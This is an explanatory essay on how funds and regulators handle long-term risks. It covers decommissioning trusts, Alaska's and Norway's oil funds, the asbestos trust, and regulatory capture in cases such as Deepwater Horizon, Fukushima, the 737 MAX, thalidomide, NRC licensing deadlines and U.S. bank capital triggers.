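Owners' estimates can be wrong too, so finished projects are better evidence. *Assessment of the Adequacy of the 10 CFR 50.75(c) Minimum Decommissioning Fund* (Short, Bierschbach and colleagues, 2012), a draft study for the NRC, reviewed four large plants that had completed decommissioning. In 2010 dollars, the cost ranged from $324 million at Trojan in Oregon to $919 million at Haddam Neck in Connecticut, where the owner had to clean up a lot of contaminated soil to a very strict standard. A formula based on a reactor's type, size and region cannot account for soil contamination at a particular site.

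The study also found large errors in the formula that partly canceled out. The allowances for project management, for decontamination and removal, and for insurance and regulation needed to rise by 100 to 250 percent, while the unit costs for waste disposal needed to fall by 50 to 75 percent. Short and colleagues proposed a new formula, but the NRC kept the old one. The NRC updates the prices every two years, but the formula is still based on engineers' descriptions of the job from the late 1970s and early 1980s.

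The formula sets only a minimum, and the owner doesn't have to submit a preliminary estimate of the real cost until about five years before a plant's expected closure. That may leave too little time to make up a shortfall. If Indian Point 3's trust had held only the minimum, its owner would have needed to find $362 million, or about $72 million a year for five years, from a plant about to stop earning money. Spending from the trusts also needs monitoring. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC could improve decommissioning trust fund oversight, OIG reports* (2025) describes an assessment for the NRC's inspector general that suggested watching more closely how owners use the money.

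A trust that is somewhat short of money but can spend it is more useful than a rich fund that can't. The comparison is slightly unfair to the fund, because the trusts pay for dismantling reactors, which doesn't require persuading another state to accept spent fuel forever.

### Alaska's dividend and Norway's guideline

Alaska's constitution has required since 1976 that at least a quarter of the state's oil and mineral royalties go into the Permanent Fund. Politicians can't spend the principal, and they have left it alone. They can spend the earnings, and a statute from the 1980s sets a formula for sharing them with residents. The state adds up the fund's net income over five years, takes 21 percent of the total and divides half of that among everyone eligible. If the fund earned $15 billion over five years and 630,000 people qualified, each would get $2,500.

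The formula worked for more than three decades. Then oil prices collapsed, and Alaska, which has no income tax or statewide sales tax, faced a large deficit. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the dividend money, which reduced each payment from about $2,050 to $1,022. A state senator and two former senators sued. In 2017 the Alaska Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the state. Alaska's constitution restricts dedicating revenue to particular purposes, and the court held that the 1976 amendment made an exception for the money going into the fund but not for dividends. The legislature therefore had to approve the dividend every year, and the governor could veto it like any other spending.

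In 2018 the legislature capped its total annual draw on the fund at 5.25 percent of the fund's average value over five earlier years, falling to 5 percent from mid-2021. Lawmakers have generally kept to this limit, but they have neither followed nor repealed the dividend formula. The 2025 dividend was $1,000, less than a third of what the formula would have given. In his budget for the following year, Governor Mike Dunleavy again proposed paying the full amount, although this would have required a large withdrawal from the state's savings. Alaska entered 2026 with two formulas in law, one for the total draw and one for the dividend, and no agreement on how to satisfy both and still balance the budget.

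The 5 percent draw may also be too high. Because the average lags behind the value of a growing fund, the true rate is nearer 4.6 percent if the fund grows by 3 percent a year before adjusting for inflation. At that rate, a fund earning 4 percent after inflation would still shrink in real terms.

Norway's oil fund, worth about $2 trillion, has a weaker rule. By law, the state's net petroleum income goes into the fund, and money can come out only through a budget that parliament approves. But the limit on withdrawals is a guideline, which parliament can ignore without breaking any law. The government announced it in 2001 with the support of most parties in parliament. Under the guideline, the government should spend, over time, only the fund's expected real return, which was then 4 percent a year. The government lowered the figure to 3 percent in 2017.

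Yet governments have mostly followed the guideline. Spending rose above 3 percent during the pandemic and later fell, and the original 2026 budget planned for 2.8 percent. The guideline allows for this, since it tells governments to spend more in a recession and less in a boom, and to spread the effect of a big change in the fund's value over several years. Alaska's dividend formula had no escape clause, so the governor used a veto. After that, legislators treated the dividend as negotiable every year.

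Norway also tightened its guideline when spending was already at or below 3 percent, so nobody had to cut anything. It was also lucky that the fund grew from about 600 billion kroner in 2001 to more than 20 trillion in 2025, which let governments obey the rule and still spend more in most years. A lasting 40 percent fall in the fund would be a much harder test, because it would reduce permitted spending from about 600 billion kroner to 360 billion. Norway could make up some of the loss from its substantial tax revenue, whereas in Alaska every dollar paid in dividends is unavailable for schools and roads.

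Alaska's record looks better if judged by whether the fund survived. Jay Hammond, the governor who championed the dividend, wanted to give every resident a personal reason to stop politicians from raiding the fund. The dividend formula failed, but the fund still exists and is worth more than $80 billion.

### An asbestos trust that cuts its own payments

Managers of some funds can't know how many people they will have to pay. Johns-Manville, once the largest American maker of asbestos products, filed for bankruptcy in 1982 because of lawsuits from people who had become ill. Asbestos can cause cancer 40 years after exposure, so many victims did not yet know they had been harmed. A trust to compensate victims opened in 1988 and at first paid claims in full. Forecasters had expected at most about 100,000 claims over the trust's lifetime, but more than that arrived within a few years, and by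 1990 the trust had nearly run out of cash.

Under a new plan in 1995, the trust paid everyone the same fraction of what their claim was worth:

payment percentage = the trust's assets / the expected value of all present and future claims.

Suppose a trust has $2 billion and expects claims worth $20 billion, so it pays 10 percent of each claim. After it has spent $1 billion on the first $10 billion of claims, new forecasts put the remaining claims at $20 billion instead of $10 billion. The percentage falls to 5, and the trust can still pay something to the last person who gets sick.

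The Manville trust's payout started at 10 percent of a claim's value, fell to 5 percent in 2001, rose to 7.5 percent in 2008 and later fell again. At 5 percent, a claimant with mesothelioma, a cancer for which the trust's standard claim value from 2002 was $350,000, would receive $17,500. The trustees don't have full control over the percentage, because lawyers for current claimants and a representative of future claimants both have a say. That representative partly solves the problem Hale described, that future victims can't lobby. Congress used the Manville trust as a model for a 1994 law on asbestos bankruptcies, which requires trusts to treat present and future claims in much the same way.

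The formula divides a shortage among claimants but does not reduce it. People who claimed early keep what they received, so a forecast that is too optimistic still favors them over later victims. The method also suits compensation better than construction, because a sick person can use 5 percent of a payment, while 5 percent of a nuclear waste repository is useless. A fund that must finish a physical project needs a way to raise more money when costs exceed the forecast, which the nuclear waste fee was supposed to provide.

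### When the purpose no longer exists

A fund can also outlive its purpose. The Boston abolitionist Francis Jackson died in 1861 and left money to turn public opinion against slavery. The United States had abolished slavery by the time the highest court in Massachusetts decided the case over his will in 1867, and some of his relatives argued that the money should go to them. The court instead directed it toward helping formerly enslaved people.

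The court used a doctrine called cy pres, from an old French phrase meaning "as near as possible". Most American states have now adopted a version of it from the Uniform Trust Code, a model law. If a charitable trust's purpose becomes unlawful, impracticable, impossible or wasteful, a court can change the terms to fit the donor's broader charitable aims. A related rule lets courts change how trustees manage or distribute money in circumstances the donor didn't anticipate.

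Judges don't use this power merely because the money could do more good elsewhere. Beryl Buck, who died in 1975, left oil stock worth around $10 million to help the needy and support other charitable causes in Marin County, California, one of the richest counties in the country. A takeover of the oil company raised the stock's value to hundreds of millions of dollars. The foundation in charge asked to spend some of the money in poorer parts of the San Francisco Bay Area, and in 1986 a court refused. Marin still had charitable needs, so carrying out Buck's purpose was neither impossible nor impracticable, even if it looked inefficient. This strictness protects donors from trustees who prefer another cause, but it also keeps some money where it does less good.

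The Nuclear Waste Fund is a federal account that Congress controls, so judges had no power to send its money to another site when officials abandoned the planned repository at Yucca Mountain. They could, however, stop the fee that utilities paid into the fund.

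## How are discretionary regulators captured?

A regulation that costs each household $5 a year may be worth hundreds of millions of dollars to an industry, so the industry hires lobbyists and the households don't notice. The economist George Stigler used this logic in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) to argue that regulation, as a rule, exists mainly to benefit the industry it covers. Governments can give firms benefits they can't secure themselves, above all protection from new competitors. For example, when Stigler wrote, the federal airline regulator had not admitted any new major airline since its creation in 1938.

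Stigler's statistics came from the weight limits that every state set for trucks in the early 1930s, when railroads were losing short-distance freight to them. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railroad station, but 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Across the country, limits were higher where farmers owned many trucks, where roads were good, and where most rail freight traveled too far for trucks to compete. These three factors explained about half of the variation in limits for four-wheel trucks.

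Weight limits are binding rules, though, and legislatures wrote most of them. Stigler's best data therefore show that an industry shaped the text of rules, not that officials misused their judgment.

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object that scholars since Stigler have been too quick to infer capture from an industry's gains, since almost any regulation benefits somebody. They would require anyone alleging capture to define the public interest, show that policy shifted away from it and toward the industry's interest, and show that the industry deliberately caused an appreciable part of that shift. They think the old airline regulator comes closest to meeting this standard, but even there they find intent hard to prove. The New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* calls the definition "exceptionally demanding" because the public interest is so hard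 to define.

It makes sense to apply such a strict test before accusing an agency of capture, and even more so before abolishing one. Carpenter and Moss suspect that most capture is weak, meaning that the agency does less good than it should but is still better than no agency. But someone designing an institution can't wait for proof of intent and doesn't need it, because the best cap in the inspection example was the same regardless of why the regulator was lenient.

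Stigler worried mostly about agencies that protect firms from competition. For safety regulators, the bigger danger is what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture, in which firms get an agency to weaken its requirements or stop enforcing them.

### Jobs after government

Researchers have measured the effect of future jobs better than any other channel of capture, because job moves are recorded. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann 2018) studied US patent examiners, many of whom leave after a few years for law firms that file patent applications. The patent office assigns applications within each specialty more or less at random, so examiners can't pick the easy ones from a firm they like. The study covered over a million applications and compared how the same examiner treated different firms.

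Patent examiners granted 12.6 to 17.6 percent more patents to firms that later hired them. An examiner who would normally grant 60 of 100 applications would grant about 68 to 71 if they came from a future employer. Examiners were also more generous to other firms in the same ZIP code as their future employer, which suggests they were trying to please anyone who might hire them. The effect was strongest in years when firms were hiring. Patents that examiners granted to their future employers later received 21 to 27 percent fewer citations, a common sign of lower quality. This is strong evidence that job prospects change examiners' decisions, which can happen without an explicit deal.

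Trial lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, showed nearly the opposite pattern. deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, followed 336 lawyers who worked on 284 accounting cases. Those who left for firms that specialize in defending clients against the SEC had been tougher while at the agency. Compared with lawyers who left for a typical firm, those who left for a firm at the 75th percentile of specialization had worked on cases with 28 percent higher damages and were 7.4 percent more likely to have charged the chief executive. Law firms that want lawyers who can win cases have reason to hire the tougher ones.

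Some evidence pointed the other way, such as weaker results for lawyers based in Washington who joined these specialist firms. The study also begins only after the SEC has filed charges, so it can't detect a lawyer who helped a future employer by never bringing a case. This is a serious gap, because declining to act is the easiest way to be lenient with a firm.

US law bars senior federal employees with salaries above a threshold ($172,400 in 2021) from contacting their old agency for a year after they leave. In *Closing the Revolving Door Comes With Tradeoffs*, Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023) studied how this affects officials while they are still in government. Using payroll records for 22 million employees, they found that salaries bunched just below the threshold in 33 agencies. They estimate that 49 percent of the staff in those agencies gave up about $6,400 in pay to stay under it.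 The SEC was exempt until 2013, and its salaries began to bunch only in 2014. SEC lawyers who were above the threshold when the restriction took effect, and so had fewer outside options, then brought more enforcement actions.

That last result is hard to reconcile with the tougher trial lawyers, but both could be true if ambitious officials work harder where future employers can see the results, as in court, and go easier where they can't. Officials would then be especially likely to go easy on delayed hazards, because one who insists on a thicker waste canister will have no visible success to show a future employer.

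A longer ban on contact doesn't seem to help much. Kalmenovitz and colleagues estimate that extending it to two years would reduce leniency by only 0.5 percent, partly because more officials would keep their salaries below the threshold. If lenient officials were twice as likely to be caught and reprimanded, leniency would fall by half, but 4.1 percent fewer people would be willing to work for the government. These figures come from a model rather than an experiment.

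### Information, outlook and pressure

Regulators depend on the industry for information, and banning them from industry jobs does not change that. The firm that designs a reactor or an aircraft knows more about it than anyone else, and an agency with a small staff has to take much of what the firm says on trust. Congress can make this worse, even without industry lobbying, by refusing to pay for engineers at the agency.

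Officials can also come to see problems as the industry does. Toynbee's *When Regulators Hire Industry Experts, Does That Sharpen Oversight — or Soften It?* describes a 2026 study of SEC accountants who review companies' financial statements. An accountant who used to work for Deloitte, for instance, was less likely to spot an error if Deloitte had audited the company. The reviewers had no financial stake in the outcome, so they probably just trusted their old colleagues' work. The bias faded as they spent more years at the SEC, which is an argument for long careers in government.

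Sometimes a regulator knows what should be done but is afraid to do it. Carpenter and Moss include threats of lawsuits and political retaliation among the mechanisms of capture. Politicians may also press an agency for their own reasons, such as cheap electricity before an election. This is capture under Carpenter and Moss's definition only if an industry is behind it, but the effect on safety can be the same. A president who can fire the head of an agency, as US presidents now mostly can, doesn't need to make an open threat.

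### Deepwater Horizon: an exception in 90 minutes

On April 20, 2010, a BP oil well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out, killing 11 workers on the Deepwater Horizon rig and causing the largest accidental marine oil spill in history. The agency that oversaw safety, the Minerals Management Service (MMS), also leased the seabed to oil companies and collected the royalties.

Four days earlier, BP had asked to place a cement plug about 3,300 feet below the seabed before temporarily leaving the well. MMS regulations normally required the plug to be within 1,000 feet, but officials could approve an alternative that was at least as safe. According to the national commission that investigated the disaster, an MMS official approved BP's request in less than 90 minutes, and it was unclear what, if anything, he had done to check that the deeper plug was at least as safe.

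The depth mattered because BP planned to replace the heavy drilling mud above the plug's position with seawater before setting the plug. Seawater is lighter, so it does less to hold back oil and gas. A limit without exceptions would have kept more mud in the well and made a blowout less likely, though it might not have prevented one. The crew also misread a pressure test that evening, and the MMS had no rule requiring the test or explaining how to do it. The government made such tests mandatory later that year.

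The evidence that this was capture is mixed. Federal investigators had found MMS employees accepting gifts from oil companies and, in one office, having sex and taking drugs with industry contacts. But the commission put a lot of weight on the agency's lack of expertise and on its conflicting duties, since presidents and Congress wanted the oil revenue. In Carpenter and Moss's book, Christopher Carrigan argues that before the spill the MMS had mostly done what politicians and the public asked of it. A fixed limit on plug depth would have helped whether or not the agency was captured, because officials could have checked a plan against it without being better informed.

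### Fukushima: a review with no deadline

The Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant stood about 10 meters above sea level. In 2008 its owner, TEPCO, calculated that a tsunami there could reach 15.7 meters, above the roughly 6 meters it had prepared for. On March 11, 2011, a tsunami flooded the site and knocked out almost all its power, and three reactors melted down.

The Japanese parliament's investigation commission called the Fukushima accident man-made. It found that TEPCO and the regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, had both known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all electricity. The agency also knew that TEPCO had done nothing about the risk, but gave it no specific instructions. That year the government also tightened its earthquake guidelines and told operators to check their existing plants against them. TEPCO was due to finish in 2009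 but internally postponed its final report to 2016, and the agency didn't make it finish sooner.

Almost every channel of capture was present. The agency belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, retired officials often took jobs at utilities, and regulators lacked the expertise to challenge TEPCO's engineers. The industry also fought new requirements, partly because it feared they would help opponents who were suing to close reactors. The commission's account comes fairly close to meeting Carpenter and Moss's standard, including on intent. The outlook that regulators shared with the industry may have mattered just as much. In the early 1990s, the country's nuclear safety commission decided that plants need not prepare for a long blackout, then asked the operators to write the justification.

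A binding rule on the height of tsunami defenses might have done no good, since whoever wrote it would probably have used the same method that gave TEPCO its low figure. A binding deadline for the safety review, with a shutdown if the operator missed it, would have been much more useful, because it would have required no forecast of the wave and would have kept the regulator from waiting any longer. A requirement that the plant survive several days without outside power or diesel generators, whatever the cause, might have helped even more.

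### The 737 MAX: Boeing's own safety assessment

Two new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In each case a faulty sensor made an automated system called MCAS push the nose down repeatedly, and the pilots could not recover.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets manufacturers' employees do much of its certification work. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the Boeing 737 MAX, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general. Congress had encouraged delegation for years, and expanded it again in a law signed a few weeks before the first MAX crash.

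Regulations already prohibited designs in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe. But Boeing assumed that pilots would recognize an MCAS failure and correct it within seconds, so it didn't classify the failure as catastrophic, and it let the system rely on one sensor. A House committee found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond in a simulator and considered the result catastrophic. Boeing did not tell the FAA. It later made MCAS about four times as powerful. The FAA officials responsible for pilot training did not know about the change when they agreed to leave the system out of the pilots' manual.

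The FAA's rule was strict enough, but it failed because the company it was supposed to bind made the judgment that determined whether it applied. A flat ban on letting one sensor control a plane's nose would have avoided this, but someone would have had to foresee the danger. In 2020, Congress instead required the FAA to check a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before delegating certain critical work.

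A rule might have made more difference after the first crash. In December 2018, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix, the MAX would have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency had told pilots how to respond to the failure and expected a software update soon, so it let the planes keep flying. A law requiring the FAA to ground any airliner whose estimated risk exceeded a sensible fixed limit would probably have stopped the MAX before the second crash. By then the FAA had its own estimate of the risk, so it didn't depend on Boeing to report the problem.

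### Thalidomide: the value of a stubborn official

In September 1960, the drug company Merrell applied to sell thalidomide in the United States, where the law let a company start selling a new drug after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. Thalidomide was a sedative already popular in Europe. The application went to Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had just joined the FDA.

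Kelsey thought the evidence of safety was poor. She kept declaring the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time, while Merrell contacted her or her superiors about 50 times. In early 1961 she read a letter in a British medical journal linking thalidomide to nerve damage, and began asking whether the drug was safe in pregnancy. Late that year, doctors in Germany and Australia connected it to severe birth defects. The drug harmed more than 10,000 babies worldwide. The United States had fewer than 20 known cases, some caused by samples that Merrell gave to doctors for trials.

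No formula then in use would have stopped thalidomide. Very large doses didn't kill laboratory animals, so by the usual measure it looked safer than other sedatives, and drug companies did not routinely test for harm to a fetus. Kelsey noticed weak data and an evasive company, and she asked a question that wasn't on any checklist. It would be hard to write a rule that could replace this kind of judgment.

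Still, the case doesn't prove that discretion beats rules in general. West Germany and Britain had no comparable review before a drug went on sale, so much of the difference in outcomes came from having a reviewer who could refuse approval. Kelsey also needed superiors who backed her. The binding rule here, automatic approval after 60 days, favored the company, and Congress ended it in 1962.

### Deadlines for nuclear regulators

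*Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025), an executive order that President Trump signed in May, requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to replace its nonbinding schedules with fixed deadlines. The NRC may take at most 18 months to decide on building and operating a new reactor, and at most a year to decide on continuing to run an existing one. The order enforces these deadlines by capping the hourly fees that the NRC can charge applicants, so if the NRC takes too long, it cannot bill for the extra work.

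The complaint behind the order is reasonable, because a regulator can be biased toward caution. According to the order, only two of the reactors the NRC has authorized since 1978 have entered commercial operation. An agency that charges by the hour has little reason to hurry. Officials also get blamed for a reactor accident, but not for the pollution from a coal plant that keeps running because nobody built a reactor to replace it. A deadline is a natural way to limit this bias.

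A deadline limits the time for a review without reducing what a reviewer has to check. Under the order, the clock should stop only if the applicant is at fault. A reviewer in Kelsey's position could still stop it by showing that the application was incomplete, but not because a safety question proved harder than expected.

Some evidence suggests that deadlines weaken drug reviews. In 2008, Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues reported that drugs the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline were later more likely to have serious safety problems than drugs it approved at other times. FDA researchers disputed the data, so the finding is only suggestive. If a reactor review missed a problem, comparable data might not appear for decades.

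The NRC has moved quickly. Power Magazine reported a year after the order that the agency had renewed 18 operating licenses and finished one review, for the Robinson plant, in less than 12 months, a record for that kind of renewal. The agency has inspected Robinson for decades and knows it far better than it would know a new design, so the fast review was not necessarily careless.

Under a final rule from October 2026, most contested hearings should finish in about a year and the simplest in about six months, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026). Hearings will now run alongside the staff's technical review instead of waiting for it, which saves months but means opponents will have to argue their case before they can read the staff's conclusions. Another October rule lets applicants reuse evidence from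 government test reactors. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing Using DOE and DOW Reactor Test* (2026) reports that applicants must still identify differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety.

Other changes remove people who might object. The order directed the NRC to cut its independent Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to the minimum the law allows. Gayed (2026), in *The NRC Just Cut Its Reactor Review Board Down to Statutory Minimums*, reports that a new rule ends the committee's mandatory review of license renewals, with public comments open until December 17. Ending these reviews is easier to defend than ending reviews of new designs, because renewals are more routine. But outside experts are one of the few checks on an agency that depends on the industry for information or has come to share its outlook.

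The order also calls for "stringent thresholds" before the NRC may demand design changes during construction. Builders have a fair case for this, because late changes can be ruinously expensive. But in the licensing example, a firm left out a safety feature because it expected the regulator to waive the retrofit. Under a rule against late changes, the firm would be certain to avoid the retrofit unless the NRC caught the omission in its review, which must now be finished in 18 months.

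Carpenter and Moss would hesitate to call any of this capture, since they think deregulation is less likely to qualify when elected politicians carry it out openly. Voters can, in principle, reverse it. Meanwhile, the incentives are lopsided because the NRC loses fees if it is late, but the order contains no penalty for approving a reactor that turns out to be unsafe.

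## Do automatic triggers stop regulators from going easy?

In 1991 Congress ordered American bank supervisors to act whenever a bank's capital fell below set levels. Until then, largely the same agencies had overseen the same kinds of banks with wide discretion, including over how many chances to give a failing bank, so the change offers a rare chance to see what automatic triggers do.

A bank's capital is the value of its assets minus what it owes. A bank with loans and bonds worth $100 million that owes $92 million has $8 million of capital, so its owners bear the first $8 million of losses. Most of any further loss usually falls on the government's deposit insurance fund.

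### Why supervisors kept insolvent lenders open

Savings and loan associations, or thrifts, used short-term deposits to fund 30-year mortgages. When interest rates soared around 1980, a thrift might earn 7 percent on its old mortgages while paying depositors 12 percent. Selling the mortgages would have revealed huge losses, but accounting rules let thrifts keep recording the mortgages at their original value.

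The thrifts' regulator mostly responded with forbearance, which means choosing not to act against a firm that has breached a requirement. According to GAO's *Thrift Industry* (1987), 445 thrifts received forbearance between December 1982 and September 1986 while below the 3 percent capital minimum. There was some reason to wait, since falling interest rates would help, and some thrifts did recover. Of 237 that were insolvent in 1982 even by ordinary accounting standards, 68 were solvent again by 1987, 92 had closed or merged, and 77 were still open but insolvent.

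Waiting was expensive because an insolvent lender has an incentive to gamble. Suppose a thrift has assets of $100 million and deposits of $102 million. Closing it now costs the insurance fund $2 million. If it stays open, it can make a property deal with an even chance of gaining $10 million or losing $20 million. The deal loses $5 million on average, but the owners favor it because they keep $8 million if it succeeds and lose nothing if it fails. The insurance fund's expected loss rises from $2 million to $11 million.

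Officials had their own reasons to delay closing insolvent thrifts. The insurance fund couldn't afford to pay off all the depositors, and closures would have made that obvious. *How Much Did Capital Forbearance Add to the Cost of the S&L Insurance Mess* argues that lenient accounting protected senior officials' careers by keeping the losses off the fund's books. Woodward (1993), an economist on the Republican staff of the House Budget Committee, wrote that some supporters of forbearance wanted the costs to arrive on "someone else's watch".

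Thrift owners also had allies in Congress. In 1987, five senators who had received large campaign contributions from Charles Keating met with regulators who were investigating his thrift, Lincoln Savings. Lincoln stayed open for two more years, and its failure cost taxpayers about $3 billion.

The Congressional Budget Office estimated that failing to close thrifts as soon as they became insolvent cost $66 billion, over half of the $127 billion bill for bailing out 1,130 of them, according to American Banker's *Eased Regulations Doubled Cost Of the Thrift Bailout, Study Says*. A critic later accused the office of trusting the thrifts' own book values, but the office denied this in American Banker's *Budget Office Took Pains in Estimating Bailout*. Even if the estimate is right, regulators could have saved the full amount only if Congress had given the insurance fund much more money much earlier.

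Supervisors were also too lenient with commercial banks. GAO's 1991 report *Bank Supervision* concluded that regulators should have used stronger measures in 37 of the 72 cases it reviewed. It recommended a "tripwire" tied to specific unsafe practices, because a bank's capital usually fell only after other problems had appeared. Congress added some standards for other aspects of banking but still based the main triggers on capital.

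### Five categories and a deadline

Congress requires regulators to sort banks into five categories by capital, under a system it named "prompt corrective action" (12 U.S.C. § 1831o).

Most of the tests compare capital with risk-weighted assets, a total in which each asset counts according to how risky the rules assume it is. A typical company loan counts in full, many home mortgages count at half their value, and US government bonds don't count at all. The leverage ratio counts every asset in full. Suppose a bank has $40 million of government bonds, $40 million of mortgages and $20 million of company loans. Its risk-weighted assets are $40 million, so $4 million of capital gives it a risk-based ratio of 10 percent but a leverage ratio of only 4 percent.

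eCFR's *Capital measures and capital categories*, part of the online federal rulebook, gives these thresholds as of July 2026:

| Category | Total capital | Tier 1 capital | Common equity tier 1 | Leverage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | 10% or more | 8% or more | 6.5% or more | 5% or more |
| Adequately capitalized | 8% or more | 6% or more | 4.5% or more | 4% or more |
| Undercapitalized | below 8% | below 6% | below 4.5% | below 4% |
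| Significantly undercapitalized | below 6% | below 4% | below 3% | below 3% |

Common equity tier 1 is mostly shareholders' money and retained profits, and the broader measures add items such as preferred shares and some long-term debt. A bank must pass every test to be well or adequately capitalized. The fifth category, critically undercapitalized, is for banks whose tangible equity is 2 percent or less of total assets.

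Each step down brings new restrictions:

- No bank may pay a dividend that would leave it undercapitalized.
- An undercapitalized bank generally has 45 days to submit a plan for restoring its capital, and any parent company must guarantee the plan up to a limit. Until the regulator accepts the plan, the bank generally can't grow, open branches or buy other companies.
- If a bank is significantly undercapitalized, the regulator must take at least one action from a list, such as making it sell shares, shrink or replace its managers. Senior executives can't receive bonuses without the regulator's written approval.
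- If a bank is critically undercapitalized, the regulator has 90 days to put it into receivership, which usually means closing it, or into conservatorship, which means running it.

The regulator can take another action instead of meeting the 90-day deadline if it explains in writing why that would work better and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) agrees. This permission expires after another 90 days unless the regulator justifies it again. If the bank's capital is still critically low in the quarter that begins 270 days after it first fell that far, the regulator must close the bank. The only exception is if the bank is solvent and improving, and the heads of both agencies certify that they don't expect it to fail.

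In the 1980s, a regulator could keep a failing thrift open by doing nothing, but the 1991 law requires two agencies to approve and document any decision to keep a critically undercapitalized bank open.

### What changed after 1991

GAO (2007) reports that the number of undercapitalized banks and thrifts fell from 1,235 in 1992 to 14 in 2005, and attributes the drop partly to a strong economy. Raj Aggarwal and Kevin Jacques (2001) found that banks raised their capital ratios after the law passed, without taking more credit risk to compensate. FDIC officials say banks often hold extra capital to stay clear of the triggers. However, new international capital standards arrived at about the same time and bank profits recovered, so it is hard to tell how much the triggers contributed.

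The financial crisis was a much harder test of the triggers. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) tracked the 569 banks that became undercapitalized between the start of 2006 and September 2010. Of these, 270 failed, all at a cost to the insurance fund. Another 223 were still in trouble at the end of the period, 46 had dissolved at little or no cost to the fund, and only 30 were open and healthy. Another 25 banks, outside the 569, failed without first crossing a trigger.

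The median loss to the insurance fund from the 270 failures was 27.7 percent of the bank's assets, even though a bank that closes with equity of 2 percent should, on paper, be able to repay everyone. Some of that loss came from selling assets in a terrible market, but much of it had probably occurred before the bank closed and not been recorded in its accounts. The median loss was only slightly lower than the 29.1 percent at failed banks that never crossed a trigger. After adjusting for the banks' condition, GAO estimated that the triggers reduced losses by 1 to 3 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

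This doesn't prove the triggers were useless. The 25 banks that never crossed one tended to be larger and may have relied more on unstable funding, so they are a poor comparison group, and we can't infer from them what the other 270 would have cost if regulators had kept them open for years. Nearly half of the failed banks had been undercapitalized for two quarters or less, whereas 77 of the insolvent thrifts from 1982 were still open five years later. Although the crisis was unusually sudden, the law probably did end the longest forbearance.

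It did much less about the earlier stages. GAO reviewed 252 failed banks and found that regulators had put 82.5 percent of them on a watch list within two years of failure. The median bank spent 631 days on the list. Yet among 60 banks that failed between January 2008 and June 2009, half faced no enforcement action until the last 180 days before they failed. That share fell to about 22 percent for later failures.

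Regulators told GAO that the triggers helped state officials close critically undercapitalized banks, whose reported capital was nearly gone, often despite heavy pressure to spare them. But the triggers also gave supervisors an excuse to wait when a bank was in trouble and its capital ratios still looked fine. They may not have caused such delays, because GAO had found similar ones before the law existed.

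GAO recommended that regulators consider additional triggers, such as one for bad loans. At the end of 2007, well before most of the failures, bad loans were 3.2 percent of assets at banks that later failed and 1 percent at healthy ones. A sensitive trigger would also catch some healthy banks, and needless intervention is costly. In 2026 a bank's category still depended on its capital, although regulators can downgrade a bank by one category for other weaknesses. American Banker's *GAO Becomes Bank Ally in Claiming Regulators Too Focused on Capital Levels* reported that bankers used GAO's findings to argue that regulators were "too hung up on capital". Yet raising the capital thresholds was one of the most popular reforms among the experts GAO surveyed.

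### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology start-ups, had over $200 billion in assets when it failed on March 10, 2023. It had never crossed a trigger and still counted as well capitalized.

The bank had put much of its depositors' money into long-term bonds while interest rates were very low. If a ten-year bond pays 1.5 percent and market rates rise to 4 percent, its price falls by about 20 percent. At the end of 2022, the bonds that the bank planned to hold to maturity were worth about $15 billion less than their value on its books, and its parent company had only about $16 billion of equity. Capital rules allowed the parent to leave out that loss, so it reported a common equity tier 1 ratio of about 12 percent, nearly twice what a bank needs to be well capitalized. Most of the deposits were above the insurance limit. When depositors became worried, they withdrew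 $42 billion in a day, and regulators closed the bank the next morning.

The thrifts had lost money in much the same way 40 years earlier, on long-term assets whose recorded value didn't change when interest rates rose. Even when capital ratios do fall, they can lag. If a bank's true capital drops by 6 points a year and its accounts are six months behind, a trigger at 2 percent goes off when the true figure is already −1 percent. Raising the trigger by 3 points would make it go off half a year earlier. A higher trigger wouldn't have helped with Silicon Valley Bank, because the reported ratio barely reflected the danger.

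Valuing every bond at its market price would have exposed the problem, but it can also make a sound bank look unsound because it leaves out changes in the value of deposits. Deposits that pay little interest become more valuable to a bank when interest rates rise, as long as the depositors stay. Silicon Valley Bank's depositors left, and no capital ratio measures how quickly depositors will leave.

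The Federal Reserve (2023) concluded that its supervisors had not fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank was and had not done enough to make it fix the problems they found. When the bank failed, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as its peers had. Staff had spent months drafting an informal enforcement agreement that they never delivered. Some also described pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting. The 1991 law was little help because it required no action while the bank's ratios were high.

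Congress and the Fed had also loosened the rules for banks of this size after 2018. Reg Report's *Bank’s board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023) quotes the Fed's finding that tougher requirements might not have saved SVB but would probably have made it more resilient.

### Lobbying over the formula

Congress wrote only one numerical capital threshold into the 1991 law, the 2 percent floor for critically undercapitalized banks. Regulators choose the other thresholds, and they mostly decide what counts as capital and how to weight each type of asset. A bank that can't persuade its supervisor to ignore a trigger can still try to get those definitions and weights changed.

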